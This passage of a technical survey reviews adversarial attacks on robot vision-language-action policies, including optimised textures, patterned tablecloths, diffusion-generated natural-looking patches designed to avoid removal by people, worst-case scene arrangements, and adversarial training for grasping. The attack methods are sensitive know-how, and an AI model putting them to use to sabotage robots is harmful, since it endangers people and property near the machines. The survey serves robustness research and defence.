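| π0.5, Spatial | Bowl | 99% | 98% | 40% | 17.9 |
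| π0.5, Goal | Plate | 97% | 97% | 77% | 6.6 |
| π0.5, Goal | Bowl | 97% | 95% | 72% | 4.9 |

On average, success fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. The noise texture alone would have lowered it to 81%, so optimisation accounts for about four-fifths of the drop. That share varies widely. For OpenVLA and the Spatial bowl, noise caused more than half of the drop, and for the Goal plate the nine-point drop beyond that from noise could be due to chance.

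The two policies failed in different ways, which failure rates alone would not have shown. On π0.5, the texture did push the arm up. In the Spatial tasks without the attack, the average vertical command was downward, at about 21% of the maximum, and the bowl's texture added an upward shift of nearly 18%. On OpenVLA, the most damaging texture shifted the arm slightly down, disrupting the robot without steering it.

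The chosen direction also mattered. With the plate in the Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded 33% of the time when the texture pushed the arm up and 91% when it pushed the arm down. Success ranged from 38% to 68% for the horizontal directions. The arm has to descend to grasp anything, so a downward push often matches the motion it would have made anyway.

Textures carried over fairly well to new tasks, with π0.5 succeeding 53% to 81% of the time on textures made for the other suite. Textures carried over between models in only one direction. OpenVLA succeeded 26% to 61% of the time with textures made on π0.5, but π0.5 succeeded 92% to 97% of the time with textures made on OpenVLA, about the same as with noise. Chen and colleagues had found a substantial effect there. Their textures had to work on fewer tasks and aimed only to change the action, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared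 the two methods under the same conditions.

Dai and colleagues tested their textures only in simulation, and drew them with the same renderer they had used to optimise them. Drawing the normal texture this way lowered success by only about two points, so the renderer alone had little effect. But an optimised texture could still work only because of a flaw in that renderer, and a test in the simulator's own renderer would have ruled this out.

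### A patterned cloth under everything

A texture on a plate has no effect on a robot that never sees the plate, so an attacker could cover the table instead. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a pattern for a 60 by 40 cm cloth that stays in place while the robot works above it. (This is not the Liu team that laid a patch under the target object.) The pattern can change each colour value of a beige cloth by up to a quarter of the range.

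The team optimised the pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, using 296 frames from four tasks, and then tested it unchanged on π0 and π0.5 in all four LIBERO suites. The controls separate the effect of the cloth's presence from the effect of its pattern. The random patterns have the same strength as the optimised one and nearly the same roughness.

| Policy | No cloth | Plain cloth | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
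|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90% | 76% | 56% | 13% |
| π0.5 | 94% | 93% | 86% | 49% |

π0's success rate fell by 77 points in total, of which the plain cloth accounted for 14, adding a random pattern for 20 and optimising the pattern for 43. Most of the plain cloth's effect came from the Long suite, where the cloth alone reduced success from 79% to 43%. The plain cloth barely affected π0.5, and optimisation caused 37 of the 45 points that it lost. Few studies in this field separate the effect of an adversarial texture so clearly from a policy's sensitivity to anything new.

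#### Two cameras and two renderers

The team also showed the pattern to only one of π0.5's cameras at a time, with a plain cloth in the other view. In 100 episodes of the Object suite, the policy succeeded 98 times with the plain cloth in both views, 88 times with the pattern in the fixed camera's view and 75 times with it in the wrist camera's view. With the pattern in both, it succeeded 34 times. The combined loss of 64 successes is nearly twice the sum of the separate losses. One clean view apparently lets the policy correct much of the error from the other, but a real patterned cloth would appear in both views, so the policy would lose that protection.

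During optimisation, the program randomly rotated, flipped and shifted the pattern on the cloth at each step, so that its effect would not depend on any part being in a particular place. Without these random changes, π0.5 succeeded 81% of the time instead of 49%.

The second detail concerns the mixed rendering. The loss rewards patterns that move the policy's internal features $z_\theta$ away from their values with a plain cloth. However, a plain cloth looks slightly different in the two renderers, which on its own shifted the features by 9% to 26%. If $b$ is that shift and $d$ the change due to the pattern, comparing a pattern in one renderer with a plain cloth in the other gives

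$$\|d + b\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + 2\,d^\top b + \|b\|^2.$$

The middle term rewards patterns that exaggerate the difference between the renderers, which would not affect a robot. Drawing both cloths with the same renderer removes $b$. In four repeated optimisations, this increased the average drop in success on π0.5 from 28 to 40 points. It made little difference on π0.

*RefCloth* also suggests that the surface matters at least as much as the loss function. π0 succeeded 49% of the time against the usual patches from Xu and colleagues' method, but only 14% when the team used that method to design a cloth. The success rate of π0.5 fell less, from 68% to 57%. A cloth covers far more of both images than a patch does, including about a third or more of the wrist camera's view in most conditions.

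All of this happened in simulation, where the cloth lies perfectly flat and its colours never change. The closest physical evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who redirected a real arm with a printed tablecloth. Their cloth also showed a recognisable picture, so it looked less suspicious than a pattern of coloured blotches.

### Patterns made to look ordinary

People working beside a robot might remove a garish bottle or cloth. The simplest way to make a pattern less noticeable is to keep it close to the original, which Chen and colleagues tried by penalising the average difference between the adversarial and the ordinary image. They kept the same maximum change per colour value as in their strongest setting. Failure rates fell only slightly. They report that even nearly imperceptible patterns made OpenVLA fail over 90% of the Spatial tasks.

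An attacker can also search only among pictures that look natural. A diffusion image generator turns a block of random numbers, called a latent, into a picture. Most latents give a plausible picture, so the attacker can search by varying the latent.

#### Searching with trial runs

*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to design textures for things like tablecloths. A small network with eight branches proposes latents for a given text prompt, and Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures. A filter removes pictures with too much fine detail, overly saturated colours or too little variety of colour. The program then runs the robot with each remaining picture in the scene. The small network learns from rewards, which at first go to pictures that shift the policy's attention, then also to those that make tasks fail, and finally also to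 those that change the arm's path.

The search doesn't need the policy's gradients, but it uses the policy's attention maps, so it isn't a pure black-box attack. It also needs many trials, which are easy to run in simulation but slow on a real arm.

The final textures caused failure on 57.9% of the tasks that the models normally complete, averaged over π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and the four LIBERO suites. The best of three earlier patch methods, UPA-RFAS, reached 44.7%, and unoptimised natural pictures reached 19.7%. With 240 test episodes per method, these differences are too large to be due to chance. When Xia and colleagues chose the textures on five tasks and tested them on five others, the lead over the best earlier method shrank to five points (34.7% against 29.7%), a difference that could be due to chance.

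"Tablecloth" is a loose name for these tests. To treat all methods alike, the team put every texture in the same upper-left region of the image. The reference condition was a plain black, white or red area in the same place, and even that seems to have disrupted OpenVLA-OFT. It completed only 60% of the Object tasks and 73% of the Goal tasks, compared with its usual rate of well over 90%. The attack rates exclude these failures, so they don't exaggerate the effect of the textures.

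The natural-looking textures did the most damage, so looking natural doesn't seem to have weakened the attack. But the earlier patches came from different search methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of appearance from the quality of the search. Running the same search without the image generator would have isolated the effect of requiring a natural appearance.

The search made the textures somewhat less natural. On one measure of distance from ordinary photographs, where lower is more natural, unoptimised pictures scored 0.16, the final textures 0.39 and UPA-RFAS patches 0.68. The team also tested a detector that had not been trained on any attacks, and set it to raise a false alarm on about 5% of clean scenes. It flagged 45% of the scenes with their textures and 98% to 100% of those with the earlier patches.

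#### Starting from an ordinary picture

DURA, the method in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, starts from a chosen picture. It converts the picture to a latent $z$, adds noise up to the halfway point of the diffusion process and then removes it in 200 steps. At each step, the program first mixes in a fifth of the latent that an undisturbed run would have had at that point, $z^{\text{clean}}$, and then nudges the result towards the attacker's goal:

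$$z_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(0.8\,z_t + 0.2\,z_t^{\text{clean}}) - s\,g_t.$$

Here $s$ is the size of the nudge. In the white-box version, the direction $g_t$ is the gradient of a loss that compares the policy's action with a target action, such as staying still. In the black-box version, the program tries 2,048 random variations, checks which bring the action closer to the target, and averages them accordingly. With 100 updates, this takes 204,800 queries to the policy. An attacker could run that many queries on a computer with a copy of the policy, but doing so on a robot would hardly be practical.

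| Patch | OpenVLA success | π0-FAST success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 86% |
| Ordinary picture | 61% | 79% |
| DURA, black-box | 14% | 0% |
| DURA, white-box | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box search over pixels | 58% | 69% |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that produces actions as a sequence of tokens. The black-box search over pixels harmed OpenVLA hardly more than the ordinary picture did, while DURA nearly stopped it from working. The natural appearance may have helped, because the image generator limits the search to smooth, coherent patterns, and random variations of these are more likely to affect the policy than random changes to single pixels. Smooth patterns also survive compression. OpenVLA still failed 90% of the tasks after very strong JPEG compression, whereas much milder compression had made the small gripper patch almost ineffective.

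With access to gradients, DURA and the best pixel-based attacks all made OpenVLA fail at or near 100% of the tasks, so these results can't show whether a natural appearance makes a patch less effective. Smaller patches would be a better test. With a DURA patch covering 2% of the image, the failure rate on the Spatial suite was 77%, but the study doesn't report the rate for a garish patch of the same size.

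DURA usually caused the action the attacker intended, as well as making the task fail. OpenVLA's actions matched the target in 82% of steps with the white-box patch and 67% with the black-box patch, compared with 25% without a patch. This comparison doesn't include the ordinary picture, so it's unclear how often a harmless picture would also make the arm stand still.

DMT-Attack and DURA both used image statistics and networks to measure how natural their patterns look. Neither tested whether people at the table would notice the pattern, which is the relevant test if the goal is to keep people from removing it.

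Xia and colleagues tested only in simulation, but the DURA team printed a patch and tried it on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when it was removed, and stopped again when it returned. This repeated change within one task is good evidence that the print caused the stops. However, the study doesn't give the number of trials for this test or show what the arm did when someone held up the original picture. The study's separate "physical" results on LIBERO are for digital patches made on a model trained with real recordings.

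## Ordinary distractors and worst-case scene arrangements

Laying a plain cloth on the table lowered π0's success rate by 14 points, and placing a random coloured square under the target lowered FastWAM's by 33. Some attackers may therefore not need an optimised pattern. Robotics researchers have measured the effects of everyday changes for years, mainly to find out whether robots will work outside the lab.

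### What each kind of change costs

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), an early large test, varied 14 features of 20 simulated tasks, from the colour of the table to the mass of the object. Success fell by 30% to 50% across these changes, and by at least 75% with all of them at once. Adding objects and changing the target's colour or the lighting reduced success the most. On a real arm, recolouring the target cut success by 83%, while changing its size did not reduce it. The policy on the real arm was trained on only five demonstrations of each task, so it had little chance to learn that colour doesn't matter.

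*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks changed in seven ways, one at a time. The test set has 10,030 variants. Under the official rules, as *DIVA* (2026) describes them, a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once. The table omits the seventh change, a reworded instruction, which lowered scores by 25 points on average.

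| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 97% | 94% | – |
| Camera position or field of view | 1% | 60% | 16% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 4% | 37% | 7% | 60 points |
| Noise or blur in the image | 19% | 77% | 79% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 32% | 77% | 70% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 4% | 86% | 80% | 30 points |
| Background and table texture | 25% | 92% | 79% | 23 points |

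Moving the camera stopped OpenVLA almost as completely as the optimised patches had. A second camera on the wrist helps a great deal. With the fixed camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded only 17% of the time. The wrist view also explains much of the tolerance to lighting, since three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time when Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera.

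Newer policies do much better on the same test. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model that completes 87.8% of the variants and 98.2% of the original tasks, and reports that π0.5 scores about two points lower. The world action model succeeds 96% of the time when the starting pose is changed, which had lowered the 2025 models' success rates by 60 points. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another VLA completed 80% of the variants and 97% of the standard tasks.

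Scores also depend on how severe the benchmark's changes are. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on 22 kinds of change made before the robot starts, and average success fell by 25 to 42 percentage points. FastWAM's success rate fell from 98% to 5% in tests that altered what its cameras recorded.

Changing the camera position also weakens policies on real robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a conventionally trained policy succeeded in 80 of 90 trials from camera positions it had trained on. From new positions, it put a battery in a box in 17 of 30 trials and took headphones off a stand in 5 of 30. The experimenters had blanked out the wrist camera, which probably made the policy rely more on the other view.

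### Extra objects, and objects in the wrong place

Real-robot studies disagree about how much an extra object harms performance. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), soft toys on the table hurt the best policy least, coloured cloths hurt it more, and handling an unfamiliar object hurt it most. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), extra objects did the most harm and lighting the least.

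Training data could explain the difference. DeepMind's policy learned from a year of demonstrations on many robots, and even its ordinary test scenes contained varied clutter. The other study's base scene had a white background and only the task objects on the table.

The type of object matters too. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) tested π0 in simulation on putting a spoon on a towel, with added objects that shared some of the spoon's features. Success fell from 86% with no added objects to 80% with one, 73% with two and 68% with three. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), a real robot running π0.5 succeeded at moving a cucumber in 7 of 10 trials under cycling coloured light, 7 of 10 on a chequered tablecloth, and 4 of 10 with a carrot beside the cucumber. Ten trials per condition are too few to rank these changes.

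Crowding hurts policies more than a single stray object does. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), every policy's success rate fell by more than half when five or more objects were near the target. Nearly all of the additional failures happened because the robot approached or grasped the wrong object. A modular planner that used a vision-language model succeeded almost twice as often as the best policy, but clutter also lowered its success rate.

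Added objects can also get in the arm's way. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 household objects. They left a gap around the target and kept at least half of it visible. Success fell from 71% to 47% for π0 and from 59% to 24% for SpatialVLA, another VLA. π0 touched an added object in 84% of the scenes and completed only 9% of the tasks without touching one. Some of the drop in success may therefore be due to collisions rather than visual confusion.

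A more revealing test places another object where the target usually sits. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that six current policies performed well with distractors that looked like the target, but often failed when a competing object occupied the target's usual position. The same policies succeeded 81% to 93% of the time in tests that masked the target in the images. Fei and colleagues likewise found that several models could handle added objects but not a displaced target. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that carried out the usual grasp even after the target had been removed.

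These policies seem to have memorised where objects are, so an attacker might only have to swap two bottles to make such a robot fail. LIBERO encourages this memorisation because its objects stay in nearly the same places throughout training. A policy trained on more varied layouts should therefore be harder to attack this way.

### Searching for the worst arrangement

Random changes to a scene show how a policy typically performs under disturbance. To estimate the worst case, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched over arrangements of ordinary things. The search can rotate the task objects (three angles), move and adjust a lamp (two coordinates, a radius and a brightness), or slide an everyday picture, such as a barcode, around the tabletop without altering the picture (two coordinates).

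For each arrangement $\mathcal T$, the program runs the simulated robot and computes

$$L(\mathcal T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(a_i^{\text{clean}}, a_i(\mathcal T)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb 1[\text{task fails}].$$

The first part rewards arrangements that turn the robot's actions $a_i$ away from its usual ones. Because a different route could still work, the second part adds a large bonus $\lambda$ when the robot fails.

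The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. Each round, it draws ten arrangements from a normal distribution, scores them, moves the distribution towards the most harmful ones and adjusts its width. It tries 500 arrangements over 50 rounds. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites for random arrangements and for those the search found.

| Policy | No change | Objects rotated | Lamp adjusted | Picture on table |
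|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7% | 50% → 88% | 13% → 35% | 14% → 64% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

π0.5 largely tolerates even the worst lighting. An ordinary picture in a random place also does it little harm, but in the worst place it makes the policy fail nearly half the time. Position alone, with no adversarial pattern, accounts for 34 of the 42 additional points.

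The figures for rotated objects are harder to interpret because the search may turn a cup onto its side or upside down, which can make it harder to grip as well as unfamiliar. Determining how many of those failures are due to the policy would require checking whether a competent planner could still do the task.

The worst arrangements are also quite specific. When the team widened the final distribution tenfold for π0.5 on the Spatial suite, the failure rate fell from 98% to 18% for rotations and from 75% to 17% for the picture. Such arrangements should therefore rarely occur by accident, and an attacker would have to reproduce them fairly exactly. The team reports failures on a real arm under all three kinds of change, but the main text gives examples without success rates.

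Searching for bad placements also works against robots without a learned policy. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) maps how often an arm sweeps through each small block of space and puts obstacles in the blocks it passes through most often. In one scene, a conventional motion planner succeeded up to 51% of the time with randomly placed obstacles and at most 4% with obstacles placed this way. The obstacles block the arm, so better vision wouldn't help.

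### Forecasting failures from edited images

*Eva-VLA* can run thousands of simulated trials, which would take too long on hardware. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to forecast from pictures alone how a real robot would perform in a changed scene. Their method ranks conditions that a person has chosen and does not search for new ones.

An image generator first edits photographs from the robot's own cameras, following an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. The program then passes about 100 edited images per condition through the policy's encoder $\phi$ and measures how far each image $o$ lies from its $k$ nearest neighbours among ordinary images:

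$$s(o) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\cos(\phi(o),\phi(o_i))\big), \qquad \text{predicted success} = 1 - \text{share of images with } s(o)>\tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ comes from the robot's normal success rate. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the program sets $\tau$ so that about 35% of ordinary images exceed it. If 90 of 100 edited images then exceed $\tau$, the predicted success rate is 10%.

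Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts in more than 500 grasping trials on a real arm, using two diffusion policies and twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person nearby and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts per condition. Both normally succeeded about 65% of the time. A person close to the table made almost no difference to one policy, but raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success to about 10%.

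The forecasts ranked the conditions in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 would be perfect). They differed from the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With 20 trials, a measured rate is typically off by about 9 points by chance, so the 10-point error is about as small as the experiment could detect, while the 19-point error is about twice what chance would explain.

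The method can't account for changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object. It also evaluates only the first image of each attempt and doesn't simulate what the robot does next.

DeepMind's later Veo system addresses that by using a video model to generate the whole eight-second attempt from the edited scene and the policy's actions. Its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.86 across the different kinds of scene change, but that figure is based on only a handful of conditions. The predicted rates were too low overall, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos. Still, the system found hazards that the team then reproduced with props. In one, the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" led the gripper to touch a person's hand.

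### What a control has to match

An experimenter who puts an optimised object in the scene changes several things at once. If $S_0$ is the success rate in the empty scene, $S_c$ the rate with a control and $S_a$ the rate under attack, the total loss splits into

$$S_0 - S_a = (S_0 - S_c) + (S_c - S_a).$$

Only the second part can count as an effect of the optimisation, and only if the control matches the attack in everything else.

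An experiment with mirrors shows how large the first part can be. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stood ordinary mirrors at the edge of a simulated table and tested five policies on eight tasks. For two of the policies, they repeated every trial with plain panels of the same size and position, and with the same starting layouts and random seeds. The plain-panel rates below are calculated from the study's counts of trials that failed with the mirror but not the panel, and the reverse.

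| Policy | Mirrors or panels | Nothing added | Plain panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | One | 68% | 26% | 22% |
| WALL-OSS | Two | 68% | 34% | 15% |
| Awomo-0.5 | One | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| Awomo-0.5 | Two | 61% | 39% | 7% |

With a single mirror, the plain panel accounts for 42 of the 46 points that WALL-OSS lost, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Without the panel trials, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of the reflection. With two mirrors, the reflection clearly matters. WALL-OSS failed 25 times with only the mirrors and twice with only the panels, and for Awomo-0.5 the counts were 42 and 3.

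The same team tested real mirrors on a Franka arm, with 40 trials per policy and condition. π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's success rates in the same conditions were 60%, 30% and 10%. These trials had no plain panels for comparison, so the upright mirror may again have affected the policies largely as an obstacle. A mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, so the reflection is a more likely cause there. The most resistant policy in simulation used the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to choose the robot's movements step by step, and lost 11 points on average across the mirror conditions.

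Comparing a printed patch with a random pattern of similar colours and roughness shows how much the optimisation added to the patch's effect. A plain sheet shows whether the policy is affected by any pattern, and an ordinary object, such as a place mat, shows whether it is affected by anything new. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) is one of the studies that report clean, random and optimised conditions side by side. The control for a textured object should have the same shape and weight, and the control for a deformed object should have a random deformation of the same size.

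*Eva-VLA* suggests that putting the control in the same place as the attack may not be enough. If an attacker has searched for the best position, the fairest control is an ordinary picture placed by an equally thorough search. Comparing an optimised patch in its best position with a random patch in random positions could make a 34-point effect of position look like an effect of the pattern.

Comparing an attack with a control also takes more trials, because the difference between them is smaller than the total loss. Distinguishing a true success rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 trials per condition. Pairing the trials, as the mirror experiment did, can reduce that number because both conditions share the same easy and hard layouts.

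### Accidents and attackers

One argument for worrying mainly about natural failures is that they are common. People bump into cameras, replace lamps and leave carrots beside cucumbers every day without meaning harm, whereas an adversarial patch requires someone with a motive and access to the table. Natural failures are also easier to repair. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, and success there rose two- to sevenfold. Success also improved under light and table colours that the new data didn't include.

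However, an attacker can create a bad arrangement instead of waiting for one to occur. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 picks a day, and an arrangement that always makes it fail arises by chance once in 10,000 picks. The robot then drops one more item a day, which the owner may never notice. Someone who knows the arrangement can set it up for every pick, or only for the one that matters. By moving a patch between objects, Liu and colleagues showed how much control an attacker can gain from placement alone.

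An attacker can also benefit from timing. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a world action model called LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the container meant to receive the object was in a new position from the start, but 29% when the container moved during the task. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6% success when made before the task and 61% when made during it. An attacker would therefore need to know when the policy handles each kind of change worst.

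Ordinary objects also have the advantage, for an attacker, that people are unlikely to find a carrot or a barcode suspicious and remove it. Optimised patterns are still useful against policies that tolerate ordinary clutter, or for making the robot do one particular wrong thing. An attacker who only wants an older or narrowly trained policy to fail may just need to move the camera.

These experiments provide no evidence of how often anyone does this deliberately. Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, in simulation or on robots under their own control. The demonstration card picker was the closest to a commercial machine. Deliberate interference in a workplace would also be hard to recognise, because a robot's log of a failed grasp looks the same whether someone moved the lamp by accident or on purpose.

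## Training grasping on adversarial shapes and against adversarial opponents

The searches described so far take a finished robot and look for something that makes it fail. A developer can run the same kind of search during training, so that the robot practises on the cases it handles worst. Training then becomes a contest between two players. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the grasping network and $a$ for the opponent's choice from a permitted set $A$, the aim is

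$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, a)\Big],$$

where the loss $L$ is high when the grasp fails and the average covers many objects and positions. The opponent picks the most damaging $a$, perhaps a tug on the object, a change to its shape or a change to the pixels, and the network learns to do better against it. Programs rarely solve the inner problem exactly. They usually alternate between improving the opponent and improving the network.

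The set $A$ largely determines what the robot learns. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained against shaking to resist a printed patch. If $A$ allows too much, the opponent wins every time and the network learns nothing.

### A second arm that shakes and snatches

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, used adversarial training to teach a real robot to grasp. An earlier project had trained a robot on about 50,000 of its own grasps, using a force sensor in the gripper to determine which ones had worked. The sensor couldn't distinguish a firm grip from one that was about to slip, so Pinto and colleagues added an opponent to expose the weak grips.

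The experiments used Baxter, a two-armed robot. Its grasping network takes small patches of a camera image as input and outputs 18 probabilities of success for each patch, one for every 10° of gripper rotation. The network first learned from 40,000 existing grasps, with no opponent. After that, whenever the robot picked up an object, a second network chose a way to dislodge the object.

The shaking opponent had 15 options, each combining one of five arm orientations with one of three directions. Each shake had a frequency of 2 Hz and an amplitude of 25 mm, which gives a peak acceleration of about 4 m/s², or 40% of gravity, if the motion was a smooth sine wave. Pinto and colleagues also reduced the gripping force from 35 newtons to 7 to help the opponent. By the earlier friction formula, a 7-newton grip at $\mu = 0.5$ can hold about 0.7 kg at rest, but only 0.5 kg at the worst moment of a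 vertical shake.

The snatching opponent controlled Baxter's other arm, which pushed its gripper onto the held object and pulled. The opponent could choose from nine places and four angles, for 36 options.

The opponent's network learned from the label 1 if the object fell and 0 if it stayed. The grasping network received the label

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the grasp failed}\\ 1 - \alpha\,\max_{u}\Phi(s,u) & \text{if it succeeded,}\end{cases}$$

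where $\Phi(s,u)$ is the opponent's predicted chance of dislodging the object with action $u$, given the image $s$ of the grasped part. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the opponent matters. With $\alpha = 1$, a grasp that the best shake would break 70% of the time gets a label of 0.3 instead of 1. The label depends on the prediction and not on the outcome of a single shake, so a poor grip that happens to survive still gets a low label.

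Over three rounds with the shaking opponent, the robot attempted 9,000 grasps. About 2,400 succeeded, and shaking dislodged the object in 500 of these. Two more rounds against the snatching opponent added 2,000 attempts, with 700 successful grasps and 200 successful snatches. For comparison, Pinto and colleagues trained another network on 56,000 ordinary grasps, more than the total for the adversarial version, to represent the alternative of using both arms to collect data.

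They tested each network on ten new objects, with ten attempts per object. A grasp counted as a success if the robot lifted the object 30 cm.

| Training | Grip at 20% of full force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent, 56,000 grasps | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking, after one round | 43% | not tested |
| Shaking, after two rounds | 52% | not tested |
| Shaking, after three rounds | 58% | 80% |
| Then snatching, after one round | 55% | not tested |
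| Then snatching, after two rounds | 65% | 82% |

The full-force test also added rubber to the fingers and let the network examine ten times as many image patches, so force alone doesn't explain the difference between the columns.

Nobody shook or snatched the objects in these tests, so the robot had become better at ordinary lifting, not just at resisting its training opponent. With 100 attempts per network, the 18-point gain at low force is unlikely to be due to chance. Pinto and colleagues also argue that 6,000 adversarial examples helped more than 16,000 extra ordinary ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker, with success rates of 52% and 47%.

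The gains were uneven. At full force, successes with one water gun rose from three to eight out of ten attempts, while successes with a hand tool fell from ten to six. Every network failed all ten attempts on a ring-shaped toy at low force and succeeded in all ten at full force. The low-force grip was probably too weak and slippery to hold the toy, regardless of how much adversarial training the network had.

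The experiment doesn't include a robot trained throughout against random shakes. Such a robot would also have learned to avoid weak grips, so it's unclear how much the learned opponent helped beyond making the test of success stricter.

*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) used human opponents, who disturbed the robot's grasps during training. The robot learned to grasp significantly better than one trained without a human opponent, because the disturbances eliminated unstable grasps. People know which way to push an object to get it out of a gripper, so they may need fewer attempts to find a grasp's weak point.

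### An object that moves to escape

The opponent can also act while the robot is planning a grasp, with no training at all. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis*, use this idea for hands with several fingers. (This team is separate from the Chen teams that attacked diffusion policies and textured objects.)

One player chooses the pose $x$ of the hand and its fingers. The other chooses a small movement $\delta$ of the object, which can combine a shift with a rotation. A function $\phi$ is negative when hand and object overlap. The grasp is firm if

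$$\phi(x, 0) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(x, \delta) < 0 \;\text{ for every small } \delta \ne 0.$$

The hand doesn't overlap the object in its current position, but any movement of the object would make the two collide. Checking every $\delta$ is impossible, so the second player searches for the largest movement that avoids a collision. The first player then moves the fingers to block that movement while keeping the fingertips near the surface. They take turns for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the object can no longer move.

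The program represents the object as a point cloud and the hand as spheres and ellipsoids to make the search fast. Planning took 0.26 seconds on average for the simplest hand and 1.04 seconds for the most complex.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 58 objects, with 100 attempts for each pair of object and hand. The simulator pushed the object for one second in each of six directions, and a grasp passed if the object moved less than 2 cm. The table compares the method to the same planner without the escaping object and to D(R,O), a learned planner.

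| Hand | With the game | Without the escaping object | D(R,O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, three fingers | 76.6% | about 75% | 78.9% |
| Allegro, four fingers | 75.7% | 35.0% | 70.5% |
| ShadowHand, five fingers | 75.0% | 40.7% | 55.4% |
| Average | 75.8% | 50.2% | 68.3% |

(The "about 75%" follows from the averages. The paper's abstract gives a larger average gain from the game, 27.4 points instead of 25.6.)

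The headline improvement of 19.6 points over earlier work applies only to the ShadowHand. On average, the new method beat D(R,O) by 7.5 points, though it did slightly worse on the Barrett hand. D(R,O) had trained on 48 of the 58 objects, which should have helped it. The best evidence for the game itself is the comparison without the escaping object. The game roughly doubled success on the two more complex hands and made almost no difference on the simplest.

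The pushes were gentle, with a force of 0.5 times the object's mass, or about 5% of its weight if the units are newtons and kilograms. On the ShadowHand, the version with the game continued to outperform the version without it as the pushes grew to 15 times that strength.

On real hands, the method succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with a LeapHand and 34 of 40 with a ShadowHand. The hand had to hold each of four objects (two cans, a drill and a mustard bottle) for three seconds. These trials show that the grasps work on hardware, but not that they work better than other methods' grasps, because no other planner was tested.

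The firm-grasp condition ignores friction, so it rejects many grasps that would hold. A two-finger grip on a box fails because the box could slide out sideways, though friction normally prevents this. Large boxes, hammers and cylindrical cans are hard to enclose fully, and with such objects the two players may never converge. In one example, a rectangular object keeps moving between a left and a right position while the hand follows it.

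### Deforming objects until a policy fails

The Berkeley search for hard-to-grasp shapes and *AdvGrasp* both measured difficulty with mechanical formulas. Goel and colleagues instead run the complete policy in a simulator on each candidate shape, then train on some of the shapes that make it fail. They call the search Geometric Red-Teaming and the shapes it finds CrashShapes.

The program represents an object as a mesh of triangles. Some of its vertices are handles, which the search moves, and others are anchors, which stay put. If the program simply dragged a handle outwards, it would produce a spike. It therefore gives each triangle a small matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes how the triangle should stretch, shear or turn. It then finds the vertex positions $V$ that fit all these matrices best:

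$$V^* = \arg\min_V \|LV - \nabla^{\top}\!AJ\|^2 + \lambda\,\|K_aV - T_a\|^2.$$

Here $J$ contains the Jacobians, and $L$, $\nabla$ and $A$ depend on the original mesh. $K_aV$ gives the anchors' current positions, and $T_a$ gives the positions they should keep. The program adjusts $J$ by gradient descent until the handles reach their targets, and the surface between the handles and anchors bends smoothly.

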